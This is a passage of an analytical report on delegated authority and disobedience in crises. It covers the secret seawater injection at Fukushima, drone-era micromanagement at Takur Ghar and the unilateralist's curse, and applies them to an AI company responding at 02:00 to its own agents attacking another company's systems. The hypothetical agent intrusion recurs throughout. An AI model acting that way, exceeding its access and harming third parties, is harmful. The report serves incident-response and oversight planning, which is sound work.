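Everyone involved therefore wanted to cool the reactor. They disagreed about whether work already under way at the plant should stop until leaders finished their discussion. The phones worked and there was one main decision to make about Unit 1, but the leaders had not finished agreeing on it, which is one of the four reasons why leaders fall behind.

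### Who had the authority to decide?

Under the rules, the shift supervisors in the control rooms decided how to operate the reactors in an accident. They referred decisions that would greatly affect the plant to its emergency center, which Yoshida ran. From noon, he also had the president's approval to inject seawater.

The industry minister, Banri Kaieda, had also used his powers under the reactor regulation law to order TEPCO to fill Unit 1 with seawater. TEPCO's headquarters and the plant both knew this by 18:05. The prime minister had a separate legal power to instruct nuclear operators during an emergency, but he had not used it to stop the seawater, so at 19:25 the only formal government instruction on the subject was Kaieda's order to inject.

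TEPCO's headquarters suspended a measure that a minister had already ordered, because the prime minister had not yet approved it. The caution is understandable, since Kan outranked Kaieda and might have been about to reverse him. But the final report describes what the prime minister's office told TEPCO during these days as "advice". The advice usually made little difference, because Yoshida had already reached a similar conclusion. When it conflicted with what he and headquarters thought necessary, they generally gave it priority, and the investigators cite decisions about water at Units 1, 2 and 3. Yoshida's defiance at Unit 1 was therefore unusual for him.

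Headquarters was still entitled to give its plant manager orders. Yoshida disobeyed his employer but did what the minister had legally ordered, so his case is less clear-cut than that of a soldier who refuses an order from the only chain of command.

### Was this mission command?

Some of what Yoshida did fits the doctrine well. He served the shared purpose, was close to the work, and asked his superiors before acting. He knew far more about the plant than anyone on the fifth floor, but his advantage over TEPCO's headquarters was smaller because its staff could follow the plant's discussions by teleconference.

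Being close to the reactor had not always given the plant manager an accurate picture. Until about 23:50 the night before, he believed that an emergency cooling system at Unit 1 was working. A faulty gauge had shown water still covering the fuel. But by 21:51 radiation in the building was so high that he had banned entry, and the investigators think he should have realized then that the system was not working.

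Yoshida disobeyed when he continued after his superiors refused, however good his reasons were, and doctrine does not cover what he did. The U.S. Army's rule for departing from orders applies to a subordinate who cannot reach the commander or has no time to ask. Yoshida had reached his superiors, explained the problem and received an answer. Even the broader Prussian rule of 1906 would not have covered him, because headquarters knew the circumstances and weighed them differently.

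Yoshida also had no agreed statement of intent to cite, and the plant's emergency plans did not cover pumping water into a reactor with fire engines. A sentence such as "cool the reactor first" might have strengthened his argument, but headquarters already accepted that priority. It would have been more useful to agree in advance on who could stop an emergency measure and whether it should continue while that person decided. An AI company could adopt a rule that the agents' network access, once cut, stays cut until a named executive orders it restored, even while executives are still discussing what to do.

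### Disobedience and concealment

Yoshida called over the man in charge of the pumping and spoke quietly, so that neither the teleconference microphone nor anyone nearby would hear. He said he was about to order the pumping stopped, "but do not stop it". He then gave the order loudly enough for the whole room to hear. Only the two of them and a few others knew it was false.

Army doctrine requires a subordinate who departs from orders to report it promptly, which lets the superior adjust everyone else's work or overrule the subordinate. Yoshida prevented both, much as Steinmetz did when he hid his headquarters from Moltke.

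For 55 minutes, TEPCO's headquarters, the government's emergency center and most of the plant's own emergency staff wrongly believed that seawater was no longer being pumped into the reactor. If the reactor's pressure had suddenly changed, they would have looked for the cause on the assumption that no water was going in. The plant decided to add boric acid, which guards against recriticality, only at about 20:45, and people who thought the seawater had stopped had little reason to hurry with it. The interim report describes no harm from the deception itself.

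The same trick could do more harm in an AI crisis. Suppose an executive tells the engineer at 02:00 to restore the agents' network access until the leadership has talked. The engineer thinks this is dangerous and leaves access off, but reports that it is back on. The executives see that the agents have stopped attacking the other company and conclude that the problem has solved itself. They may then let the agents run overnight, or tell the victim that the danger has passed.

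Yoshida had at least one honest alternative. He could have told headquarters that he was continuing under the minister's order, and asked them to find out at once whether the prime minister, who could settle the matter, wanted to withdraw it. Headquarters might then have ordered the pump crew to stop, and he may have feared that. But open refusal would have given his superiors accurate information, whatever legal protection someone in his position has.

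Once the approval came through at 20:20, the plant manager could have told headquarters the truth without putting the cooling at risk. Instead he announced a restart, and officials described the earlier pumping as a test. The false time entered the record, and *Status of Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1* (2011), a Japanese status sheet from 23 March, still lists seawater injection as beginning at 20:20. Someone who believes that only deception will prevent a disaster might defend the first 55 minutes of it, but continuing it for the next ten weeks is much harder to defend.

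### An unreported decision at Unit 3

A decision at another reactor a few hours later shows how failing to pass on information can do damage even when nobody intends to deceive. Operators at Unit 3 were relying on a high-pressure cooling pump that was running below its normal range, and they worried that it would break. They planned to switch it off, open a valve to lower the reactor's pressure, and then use a weaker diesel fire pump. A few members of the plant's operation team agreed to the plan, but they were busy and did not tell their section chief.

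The operators stopped the pump at 02:42 on 13 March. The valve failed to open at 02:45 and again at 02:55, probably because the batteries were too weak. Within an hour the pressure in the reactor had risen to more than six times what the diesel pump could produce, so no water could get in. Colleagues at the emergency center heard about the failed attempts but again did not tell their chief. Neither Yoshida nor headquarters knew at the time that the pump was off.

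Unit 3's fuel melted during the period without water after operators stopped the old pump, according to *Accident Progression at Each Unit of Fukushima Daiichi* (Mizokami, 2024), a TEPCO specialist's Japanese-language slides for Japan's Atomic Energy Commission. Keeping the old pump running might not have prevented this, because TEPCO later concluded that it may already have been delivering less water before the operators stopped it.

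The operators had a sensible plan and did not disobey anyone. But if Yoshida had known about it, he could have asked whether the batteries would open the valve before they shut off the pump, or sent for more batteries as soon as the first attempt failed. Reporting gives other people a chance to catch a mistake, which matters most when the person acting is confident.

### How people reacted

The Japanese parliament took up the supposed interruption that spring, and TEPCO questioned Yoshida about it on 24 and 25 May. He told the company the truth, citing among his reasons an investigation by the International Atomic Energy Agency and other upcoming international assessments.

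TEPCO corrected its story the next day, according to a Kyodo news agency report carried by the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *TEPCO continued seawater injection at reactor without interruption* (2011). Muto, who had told Yoshida in March that he had to suspend the injection, now called the decision to continue "technically reasonable". He also said TEPCO was considering punishing Yoshida for not reporting the facts promptly. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, criticized the company and warned that the public would lose trust unless TEPCO reported facts accurately.

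When Yoshida was about to leave his post for medical treatment in December, The Japan Times wrote that some people criticized him for acting unilaterally and others credited him with keeping the crisis from getting worse.

Muto was right to separate the decision from the failure to report it, and an AI company could do the same. But if the company punishes everyone who admits to secretly departing from orders, the next person may never admit it. A lighter penalty for someone who comes forward within hours would encourage earlier reports, and so would a record of treating staff fairly when they openly refuse an order.

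### How much water reached the reactor?

The claim that Yoshida kept the crisis from getting worse depends on the water reaching the fuel. Doubts arose in late March 2011, when workers found a large amount of water in a condenser at Unit 2, where it should not have been. The Japan Times' *Water from fire trucks didn't reach Fukushima No. 1 reactor cores* (2013) reports that TEPCO investigated the pipes and found that the fire engines had pumped several times as much water as the reactors needed, but part of it had gone down pipes that did not lead to them. Workers could not close the valves on those pipes because of the radiation.

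TEPCO then tried to calculate the loss at Unit 1 in TEPCO's *Evaluation into the amounts of water injected to Unit 1*. Its engineers treated the pipes as a single line that split into several branches. One branch led to the reactor, and the two main leaks led to the condenser and a storage tank. They calculated the flow Q in each branch as

Q = √((P′ − P − ΔH) / C)

where P′ is the pressure at the split, P the pressure at the far end, ΔH the pressure needed to lift the water, and C the resistance of the pipe. The flows in all the branches had to add up to what the fire engines pumped. The reactor was under pressure and the condenser and tank were not, so much of the water took the easier route.

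From 19:04, the fire engines pumped an estimated 32.4 cubic meters of water an hour, of which about 10.8 reached the reactor, 16.5 went to the condenser and 5.2 went to the tank. At that rate, the reactor received roughly 10 cubic meters during the 55 minutes when Yoshida was supposed to have stopped.

Even that estimate may be too high. The calculation assumes that the fire engines pumped at 1 megapascal (MPa), about ten times atmospheric pressure. At about 04:00 the next morning, the recorded pressure was 0.46 MPa, below the 0.5 MPa assumed inside the reactor. If both figures were right, no water could have flowed in at that moment. A sudden loss of cooling water might also have quickly changed the pressure in the surrounding containment vessel, but that pressure changed little when the fire engines stopped on 14 March. TEPCO concluded that the flow into the reactor might already have been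 zero.

According to Mizokami, Unit 1's fuel melted on 11 March, the day before the argument about seawater, and hardly any water from the fire engines entered the reactor until workers changed the injection route on 23 March. These analyses all come from TEPCO, but the company had no obvious motive to show that its main emergency measure had largely failed.

### Judging the decision without hindsight

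Yoshida didn't know that the water was leaking away. He had presumed since about midnight that the fuel was badly damaged, and he was trying to stop the damage from getting worse. The safety commission's chairman saw little danger of recriticality. Seawater had also been going into the pipes for 21 minutes, so a pause would have done little to save the reactor for future use. Given that information, continuing was reasonable whether or not the water reached the fuel. Headquarters should also be judged by what it knew at the time, and it did not know that Kan would approve within the hour.

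The outcome is nevertheless poor evidence for the value of defying headquarters. The fuel had already melted, so nobody could have saved the reactor that evening. If Yoshida had obeyed and then restarted without trouble, the reactor would have lost 55 minutes of a water flow that was small and perhaps zero. According to TEPCO's records, the fire engines stood idle for more than twice as long later that night, from 21:45 to 23:50.

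An earlier, less famous delay probably mattered more. At 17:12 on 11 March, Yoshida told his staff to consider using fire engines to get water into the reactors. The plant had 12 emergency teams, each with duties written for foreseen accidents. The firefighters put out fires, the operation team was responsible only for indoor pipes, and the recovery team repaired broken equipment. For almost nine hours, no team seriously treated the order as its responsibility. The investigators think quicker work might have slowed the damage to the fuel. Yoshida had left the method to his subordinates, as mission command recommends, but had not assigned the job to any team.

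## Do live surveillance and constant communication undo delegated authority?

TEPCO's managers could follow the discussions at Fukushima Daiichi by teleconference, so they were able to overrule Yoshida within minutes. Superiors have been able to intervene from a distance since the telegraph, and live drone video has greatly extended that ability. Constant contact often undoes delegated authority, because people who can watch an operation tend to take it over, even when they see only part of it. But the same technology can give subordinates the information they need to decide for themselves, provided their superiors don't intervene.

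### How watching turns into taking over

Suppose a general is watching live video of a platoon approaching a village. If the platoon makes a mistake, people will ask why he saw it and did nothing. Staying silent feels like a decision, so he picks up the radio. His instructions may be right, but he sees only rooftops, while the lieutenant can talk to the villagers. Next time, the lieutenant waits for the radio call, and the general notices the hesitation and watches more closely.

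The U.S. Army's summary of a 2025 thesis by Major Salvatore Corrado describes much the same cycle. Senior leaders see a tactical commander depart slightly from what they expected and feel compelled to step in. Over time, these interventions erode trust and make subordinates less inclined to decide anything themselves.

Technology is only one cause of tight control from above. Breaking Defense (2017) points out that American leaders in Iraq and Afghanistan also imposed strict rules because they feared that civilian deaths would drive more people to join the insurgency and weaken support at home. A general with the same video but less to fear from a mistake might have left the platoon alone.

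### What the telegraph changed

Singer's *Tactical Generals* (2009) reports that British generals at home used the telegraph to send daily plans to the front during the Crimean War of 1853–56. *Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke, Chief of the Prussian General Staff (1886)*, from German History in Documents and Images, notes that Moltke was known for using telegraphs and railways to direct troops before a conflict. Unlike the British generals, his staff did not use the telegraph to manage operations in detail once the fighting began.

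History Is Now Magazine reports that after Ulysses Grant's army crossed the Rapidan River in 1864, none of its corps ever lost direct communication with him, and that he issued orders and read reports every day. Yet Grant let Sherman choose his own methods that year, which suggests that a commander can be in constant contact and still delegate.

Grant learned from a telegram only what someone at the front had decided to write, so he still depended on that person's judgment. Live video seems to remove this dependence, so a superior can much more easily believe that he understands the situation as well as the people in it do.

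### Takur Ghar, 4 March 2002

In March 2002, during Operation Anaconda, American and Afghan forces fought al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Afghanistan's Shah-i-Kot valley. Predator drones sent live video of the fighting to command centers around the world. According to a news report from that month, reprinted in Techdirt's *Beaming The Battlefield Home* (2002), officials in Washington had never before had a continuous live view of Americans in ground combat.

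The most instructive part of the operation took place on Takur Ghar, a 10,000-foot mountain where a team of Navy SEALs was to set up an observation post. *Pitfalls Of Technology* (Milani, 2003) reconstructs the battle. Milani, an Army colonel, climbed the mountain three weeks after the battle and interviewed most of the participants. The times below are local.

| Time | On the mountain | At distant headquarters |
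|---|---|---|
| About 03:00 | Enemy fire hits the SEALs' helicopter, and Petty Officer Neil Roberts falls out as it escapes | No live picture of the summit for almost an hour and a half |
| 04:58 | The other SEALs return to the same spot to rescue him, and soon retreat under fire | Staff watch by drone |
| After 05:15 | Army Rangers fly toward the battle, believing they will guard the first helicopter, which has crash-landed 7 kilometers away | Staff order the Rangers to land away from the summit |
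| 05:52–06:07 | A fighter attacks a bunker and dies | Viewers think the attacker is Roberts |
| About 06:15 | The first Ranger helicopter lands on the summit, and a rocket-propelled grenade hits it | Staff watch helplessly |

The officer in charge of reconnaissance was in a vehicle within sight of the mountain. He had no drone video or staff with him, but he had working radios and a liaison officer at the main ground force's headquarters. He quickly worked out that Roberts must be the only American on the summit. He wanted a gunship to fire on parts of the mountain so that Roberts might escape, but its crew held back because they could not tell whether other Americans were with Roberts.

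Early in the fight, the commander of the special operations task force told this officer to hand control to the task force's staff in Oman, more than a thousand miles away. According to Milani, the main reason was that the staff had the Predator video. But they could not hear the local radio traffic, including some requests for fire support, and they had to send instructions by satellite radio, which the commander knew was unreliable.

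The staff correctly told the Rangers to land away from the summit, but the order passed through several people over a bad connection, and the helicopter crews either misunderstood it or never received it. The first Ranger helicopter landed on the summit under fire, the third helicopter to do so. Four of the men aboard died almost at once and a fifth died later. Counting Roberts and one of his rescuers, the battle killed seven Americans.

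Milani argues that, if left in control, the reconnaissance officer would have insisted on a different landing site and could have told the pilots directly, over a more reliable radio. That is uncertain, but the task force's commander conceded at a review in May 2002 that it would probably have been better to leave the officer in control. The commander had taken over because his staff could see the mountain, but he hadn't given enough weight to whether they could reliably talk to the people on it.

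### What the viewers thought they saw

The video was also misleading. The drone flew more than a mile above the summit, and Milani compares the picture to 20/200 vision, roughly the eyesight of a legally blind person. General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the American ground forces, thought he saw three enemy fighters capture and execute Roberts. Others thought they saw Roberts storm a bunker with his pistol, and a senior officer repeated that version at the memorial service.

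The physical evidence contradicts it. Roberts was dead before the other SEALs returned at 04:58. The man who attacked the bunker an hour later was an enemy fighter wearing trousers from Roberts's rucksack.

In 2003, Milani could not establish who had been shooting back from inside the bunker. In 2015, after the Air Force reanalyzed the video and autopsy, he concluded that it was probably Technical Sergeant John Chapman, whom the SEALs had left for dead. The team leader had always insisted that Chapman died before they withdrew. If Milani is right, people at two headquarters watched Chapman fight alone for his life and thought his attacker was the American.

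Some of the mistakes that night had causes other than distance. The SEALs' team leader had little darkness left, so he and the aircrew agreed to land directly on the summit. This broke a basic rule of reconnaissance, but a gunship had scanned the mountain and reported it clear. He had also discussed the delay with his parent headquarters instead of the reconnaissance officer, so the officer did not hear about the new landing site. Washington Monthly's *War by Video Conference* (2005), a review of a book about Anaconda, blames the operation's wider problems on turf wars, poor intelligence and a badly flawed command structure.

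*Phantom of Takur Ghar*, an Air Force article by Thompson, describes how the Predator drone's crew also provided close air support to the troops on the mountain. In that role, the crew helped the troops rather than replacing them.

### "Tactical generals"

Singer uses the term "tactical general" for a senior officer who makes decisions once left to people several ranks below. One four-star general proudly told him about watching a compound by drone for two hours, then ordering a strike and choosing the size of the bomb.

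That general reasonably argued that he would have to answer for any civilian deaths, so he wanted to make sure the strike went as he intended. Singer accepts that nobody knows a commander's intent better than the commander, but he objects that the general was doing a junior officer's job instead of his own, which no junior officer could do for him.

When senior officers can watch from a distance, a unit may also get orders from more of them than it can obey. During Anaconda, officers as far away as Florida and the Pentagon called Hagenbeck's staff with suggestions, or just to get details for their own generals' morning briefings. A Marine officer in Afghanistan received incompatible orders from three senior commanders. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third to do no more than patrol within five miles of his base. He took the town,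 but he was a veteran who felt secure enough to risk his career.

Even a detailed display leaves things out. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, General Tommy Franks saw a map with no Iraqi units near several of his own. He concluded that his units were idle and berated the commander of his land forces. Those units were in fact in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against groups too small to have their own symbols on the map.

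A former Predator squadron commander told Singer about a longer-term worry, that lieutenants who learn that people at headquarters always know better will eventually become colonels and generals without having practiced making decisions.

Singer's evidence is mostly anecdotes, many from anonymous officers with an obvious grievance. The anecdotes show that the problem exists, but he doesn't count how often senior officers intervened or how often they prevented a disaster by doing so.

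### When shared information helps subordinates decide

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded a U.S. special operations task force in Iraq in the mid-2000s, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In his 2015 book *Team of Teams*, he describes a daily video conference that he opened to thousands of people across the military and intelligence agencies. Team leaders heard the reasoning behind decisions as well as the latest facts, and he let them approve more of their own operations. He could watch raids live but tried not to interfere, a practice he called "eyes on, hands off". By his account, the task force went from 18 raids a month in 2004 to 300 two years later, with few extra people.

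The figures show that the task force carried out many more raids, but not that sharing information caused the increase or that the additional raids were well chosen. The task force was also gaining experience and improving its intelligence during those years. McChrystal later founded a consulting firm that teaches his approach, so he has a financial interest in this explanation.

Some independent evidence is consistent with his claim, though none tests it directly. Leggatt found that the groups closest to a commander understood his intent best. At Takur Ghar, the reconnaissance officer understood the situation well partly because liaison officers kept sending him information. Hagenbeck told Defense and the National Interest's *Anaconda Object Lesson* that pilots and soldiers, rather than headquarters, had worked out in two or three days of direct contact how to combine ground attacks with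 air strikes.

Richard Farnell, an Army officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, distinguishes between knowing what is happening and agreeing on what it means. Two teams can draw incompatible conclusions from identical data, as the viewers of the Takur Ghar video did, because they have different assumptions or incentives. A daily conference, unlike a shared video feed, gives people a chance to discover these differences.

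McChrystal's approach also depended on his own restraint. Another general could have used the same equipment to approve every raid himself.

### Jamming and AI-assisted command

Armies now have to prepare both for losing contact with their units and for having more contact than ever. Breaking Defense warned in 2017 that technologically advanced adversaries had studied how to cut the links American units relied on. In Ukraine, both sides jam radio and satellite navigation signals, so a unit can suddenly lose contact with its headquarters.

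A unit isolated by jamming has to make its own decisions, even if it has not learned how. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* notes that Ukrainian and foreign observers credited mission command for Ukraine's tactical superiority early in the war. They may be right, though the effect of good command is hard to separate from the advantages of defending one's own country.

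Ukraine has also built DELTA, a cloud-based command system that serves its entire military. One of its applications searches thousands of video streams at once for enemy equipment. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) illustrates how such a system could support delegation. In their example, a Ukrainian captain receives a single alert about an armored column and requests a strike, while analysts at headquarters study the rest of the battlefield.

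Matei and Reed want detailed data to flow up and short, relevant guidance to flow down, with AI condensing the information. They cite research showing that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. But the Rangers at Takur Ghar had far too little information. A system that filters what subordinates see has to predict what they will need, which is hardest in events nobody planned for.

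Officers studying the question in 2025 disagreed about how live information would affect mission command. In the U.S. Army's summaries of their work, Captain Stephanie Albanese warns that mission command could fade once senior commanders receive the same information as front-line units at the same time, because those commanders could then make quick decisions themselves. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald argues that a shared picture of the situation lets subordinates act independently without losing track of each other. Matei and Reed mostly agree with McDonald but concede that greater visibility can tempt leaders to supervise every decision.

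Most of this work is argument rather than measurement. Matei and Reed report that the Maven Smart System, an American targeting tool, processes satellite images in under a minute instead of 12 hours, but this doesn't show whether a captain or a general will use the time saved.

AI could also weaken initiative even if no general interferes. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes automation bias, in which people under pressure follow a computer's recommendation without checking it. A lieutenant who always does this is letting software make the decisions that were delegated to the lieutenant.

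### Constant contact in an AI company

An AI company is much better connected than an army under fire. At 02:00 the engineer can phone the executives, post in a chat channel or share a screen, and a rota of deputies can cover for anyone who is out of reach. Broken communications are therefore a weaker reason for delegation in a company than in a war. Communications could still break down if the AI system disrupted the network, or if its agents could read the company's chat and staff were afraid to use it.

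The stronger reasons for delegating authority are speed, volume and local knowledge. Even if an executive answers at once, the engineer still has to explain the problem, and the executive may want to consult colleagues. If this takes 25 minutes, the agents have 25 more minutes inside the other company's systems.

When several things go wrong together, an executive can receive more alarms than they can handle, however good the phone line is. Suppose the executive needs ten minutes to understand each alarm and make a decision, and twelve alarms arrive every hour. The executive can handle six, so the backlog grows by an hour's work every hour.

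Local knowledge matters less in an AI crisis than it did at Takur Ghar, because an executive can open the same logs as the engineer. The engineer's main advantage is knowing what an ordinary night looks like. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, summarizes the sociologist Charles Perrow's doubts about delegation in complex systems where one failure quickly sets off another, since people at lower levels cannot foresee how failures elsewhere will affect them. This is a good argument for letting executives watch, and for letting them make the decisions that affect several teams.

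Executives who join the chat may take over without meaning to. If one of them types "Are we sure about this?" out of curiosity, the engineer may read it as an order to wait. Something similar happened at Fukushima, where the prime minister's questions about seawater apparently reached the plant as a request to stop pumping.

### Rules for watching without taking over

A company could reduce this danger by agreeing on a few rules in advance. These rules are inferred from the military cases, so the company would have to test them in drills.

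Joining the channel should not give an executive authority over the incident. The engineer stays in charge until an executive writes that they are taking over and the engineer acknowledges it. The executive should also have a better reason for taking over than being able to see the logs. It might be that the decision is reserved for executives, or that the executive knows something that would take too long to explain.

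Executives who are watching should pass on any fact the engineer may lack, such as an authorized test. They should send their questions to a duty officer so that the engineer can keep working. The same arrangement would have spared Hagenbeck's staff many phone calls. If the engineer announces an action under command by negation, an executive who objects should write "stop" rather than ask a question, which may or may not be an objection.

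Anyone who gives an instruction should ask the recipient to repeat it back. This takes seconds, and it might have revealed that the Rangers' pilots had not understood where to land.

These rules would occasionally delay an executive who had spotted a real mistake. To find out whether the delay was worth it, the company could record every takeover and review afterward whether it had helped. A year or two of these records would give the company better evidence about its executives than Singer had about generals.

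## When does delegation make decisions faster but worse?

Letting the engineer decide at 02:00 without executives helps only if the engineer is likely to decide well. Delegation makes a decision faster but worse when the person deciding makes more mistakes than the leaders would. It can still be worthwhile if waiting would do enough harm. Army doctrine gives no method for weighing the considerations for and against loosening control, so a rough calculation is useful.

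### What an hour of delay is worth

An organization should delegate a decision when the expected cost of local error is less than the expected cost of central error plus the cost of delay:

L × C < H × C + d × t

Here C is the harm from a wrong choice, L is the chance that the engineer chooses wrongly, and H is the chance that headquarters does. Headquarters takes t hours to decide, and each hour of delay adds harm d.

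Suppose that in the 02:00 case a wrong choice does 100 units of harm, the engineer is wrong 40 percent of the time, and the executives are wrong 10 percent of the time but need 1.5 hours to decide. These numbers are invented. Letting the engineer decide has an expected harm of 40. Waiting for the executives has an expected harm of 10, plus 1.5 times the harm from each hour of delay. Delegation is therefore better only if an hour of delay does more than 20 units of harm. The 40 percent error rate may be realistic, since nearly half the responses in Shattuck's study failed to match what the battalion commander expected, even on the most generous count.

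Small changes to the case move the break-even point a long way.

| Change to the 02:00 case | Delegate if an hour of delay costs more than |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Drills cut the engineer's error rate to 25% | 10 |
| Executives get a poor summary and are wrong 30% of the time | About 7 |
| A deputy can decide within 15 minutes | 120 |
| The wrong choice is easy to undo and costs only 5 | 1 |
| The wrong choice is permanent and costs 1,000 | 200 |

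A company has much less reason to delegate if it can reach a competent deputy in 15 minutes. Whether a mistake can be undone matters even more. A long wait is justified if the mistake would be permanent, but almost no delay is worthwhile if the engineer could undo it the next morning.

The expected damage from delay also depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. Suppose a real intrusion does 50 worth of damage an hour. If half of all such alarms are real, the expected damage is 25 an hour and the engineer should decide. If only a quarter are real, it is 12.5 and the engineer should wait. Nobody can estimate that likelihood well at 02:00, but a company could estimate it beforehand from its record of past alarms. The expected damage would still be a rough figure, because damage rarely builds up evenly. The agents might do nothing for an hour and then copy a customer database in a minute.

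The engineer could also cut the agents' network access at once and leave the remaining decisions to the executives. If the cut stops the damage but causes a loss of 2 by interrupting work, the total expected loss is 12. The other 10 comes from the chance that the executives still choose wrongly. That total is far lower than the 40 expected if the engineer decides everything, and it is lower than the expected loss from waiting if each hour of delay adds more than about 1.3. The advantage shrinks if the agents have left a program running on the other company's computers.

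### When any one of ten people can act

The calculation so far covers one engineer, but a different problem arises when several people can each act on the same event. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the person with the most mistaken judgment can decide for everyone. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner to do it. Thomas Austin released them in 1859, thinking that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

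Suppose ten engineers see the same harmless traffic, and any of them may publish a warning about it. Each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40 percent. In general, if N people each have a probability p of acting wrongly, the chance that somebody does is

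1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody in this example has to be selfish or reckless. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person wants the best for everyone and estimates the value of an action with some random error, as likely to be too high as too low. The average estimate would usually be fairly accurate, but the highest one determines what happens. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes the same problem in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

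The chance of a wrong warning depends on how many people can act on one event, which may be far fewer than the number authorized. If the ten engineers take turns and only one is on duty, the chance is 5 percent. It also falls toward 5 percent if all ten rely on the same faulty dashboard, because they will tend to be wrong together, but then a second opinion helps little.

The problem is milder for reversible actions, but it remains. Bostrom and colleagues mention the resources needed to undo mistakes, the harm done before anyone notices, and the risk of a tug-of-war. One engineer might cut the agents' access while another, equally sure of being right, keeps restoring it.

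### Three remedies, and the danger of a veto

The simplest remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. At 02:00, a colleague might recognize the traffic as a test. But discussion takes time, and people may still disagree after hearing the same facts.

Another remedy is to allow for the curse when judging one's own opinion. The engineer would ask, "If I turned out to be the only one of us who wanted to publish this, would I still think it was right?" Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be in one version of their model. In it, the true value of an action averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and people's estimates carry errors of the same size. If two people are able to act, each should act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people could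 apply such a formula reliably, but the engineer's question is easy to remember.

The remaining remedy is to let the group or one of its members decide, even if others privately disagree. People can follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In the model, even letting the tallest person decide avoids most of the loss, because it leaves only one decision-maker. A duty rota also leaves only one decision-maker, and a company can choose the people on it for relevant qualities.

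An imaginary vote among colleagues would suit an engineer who is alone at night. Drills in which engineers compare their answers would make those votes easier to guess. The engineer should not count colleagues' silence as a vote against acting, since most of them are asleep. The engineer would also have to decide whose votes to count. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone the decision affects. That would include the company under attack, which would presumably vote for a private warning.

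Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. Suppose a company can stop a dangerous run only if ten people approve, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing. About 40 percent of necessary stops would then fail. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse, except that one person can block an action instead of taking it alone, and cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as examples.

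Requiring any two of the ten to agree is a compromise. It lowers the chance of a wrong action from about 40 percent to about 9 percent, and at least two of the ten would usually support acting in a real emergency. But if only two people are awake, each has a veto. If each would recognize a real emergency 80 percent of the time, and they judge independently, they will agree to act in only 64 percent of real emergencies.

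There is a serious historical objection to this caution. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that history favors people who act alone, and that the 2016 paper concedes this. In that paper, Bostrom and colleagues say only that it is unclear whether more conformity would have improved history. They suggest that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, or that past societies discouraged independence so strongly that the curse partly corrected for it.

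If commercial pressure already makes staff at an AI company reluctant to stop a run, a rule against acting alone would make them more reluctant. The company should find out whether staff stop runs too often or too rarely before deciding how much to limit their freedom to act alone.

### Dayan's brigades in the Sinai

Independent decisions can also cause harm when each is reasonable but nobody coordinates them. When Israel attacked Egypt in October 1956, Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, gave his commanders a target, a route and a deadline. He told them to report their advances but not to ask for more men or vehicles, because he had none left to send. This left him with almost no influence over the battle once it began.

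His brigade commanders failed to coordinate their movements. In one case, a brigade just watched while two others fought. Dayan wrote afterward that "our capacity for misadventure" had been limitless.

Time's *100 Hours*, a review of Dayan's diary of the campaign, describes an engagement in which the Israelis knocked out eight of their own unmarked tanks in five minutes. Time attributes the confusion to sudden mobilization, which Dayan had delayed to surprise the Egyptians, so tighter control of the brigades might not have prevented it. The Spectator (1957) described Israeli battle leadership as excellent but planning and staff work as weaker, which also suggests that some of the trouble came from poor preparation rather than delegation.

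Israel overran most of the Sinai within 100 hours and lost 172 dead in the war, by Time's count. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Diary of the Sinai Campaign*, it needed to act while the world was watching Britain and France, so Dayan may have been right to accept more mistakes in exchange for speed. But better staff work could have prevented some of those mistakes without slowing anyone down.

At an AI company, too, a security team tracing the intrusion might connect to the same servers as the agents, and an engineer who didn't know this could mistake the team for the attacker and block it. If everyone posted their actions to a shared log, the engineer could tell the team from the attacker. Posting takes a few seconds and doesn't require anyone's permission.

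### Which AI decisions suit delegation?

It helps to sort the decisions in an AI crisis by whether anyone can undo the action, how far it affects other people, and whether the law clearly allows it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways to respond to a dangerous model that customers are already using, from limiting the number of requests to destroying the model and its data. It advises developers to settle in advance who may order each response but does not recommend how to divide the authority. The division below is this report's own reasoning.

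| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Effect on others | Legal ambiguity | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a training agent's access to tools | Yes, usually within minutes | Small | Low | Engineer on duty |
| Pause a training run | Yes, if there is a recent saved copy | Mainly one team | Low | Engineer on duty |
| Withdraw a model from customers | Yes, but not the harm caused by the outage | Possibly large | Medium, because of contracts | Senior manager on duty |
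| Publish a warning | No | Large | High | Executives |
| Delete a model | No, unless another copy exists | Investigators may lose evidence | High | Executives, after legal advice |
| Act against another party's systems | Often not | Direct and hard to predict | Very high | Nobody, without the owner's consent or legal authority |

Pausing a run is the best candidate for delegation. O'Brien and colleagues compare this kind of shared authority to the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line trigger a pause. The comparison is weaker when a stop would lose a lot of work, as in the 02:00 case, where it would lose two weeks' worth. If the loss is that large because the last usable copy of the model is two weeks old, the company could reduce it to about a day by saving a copy every day. It could then trust more people with the decision, even if their judgment were no better.

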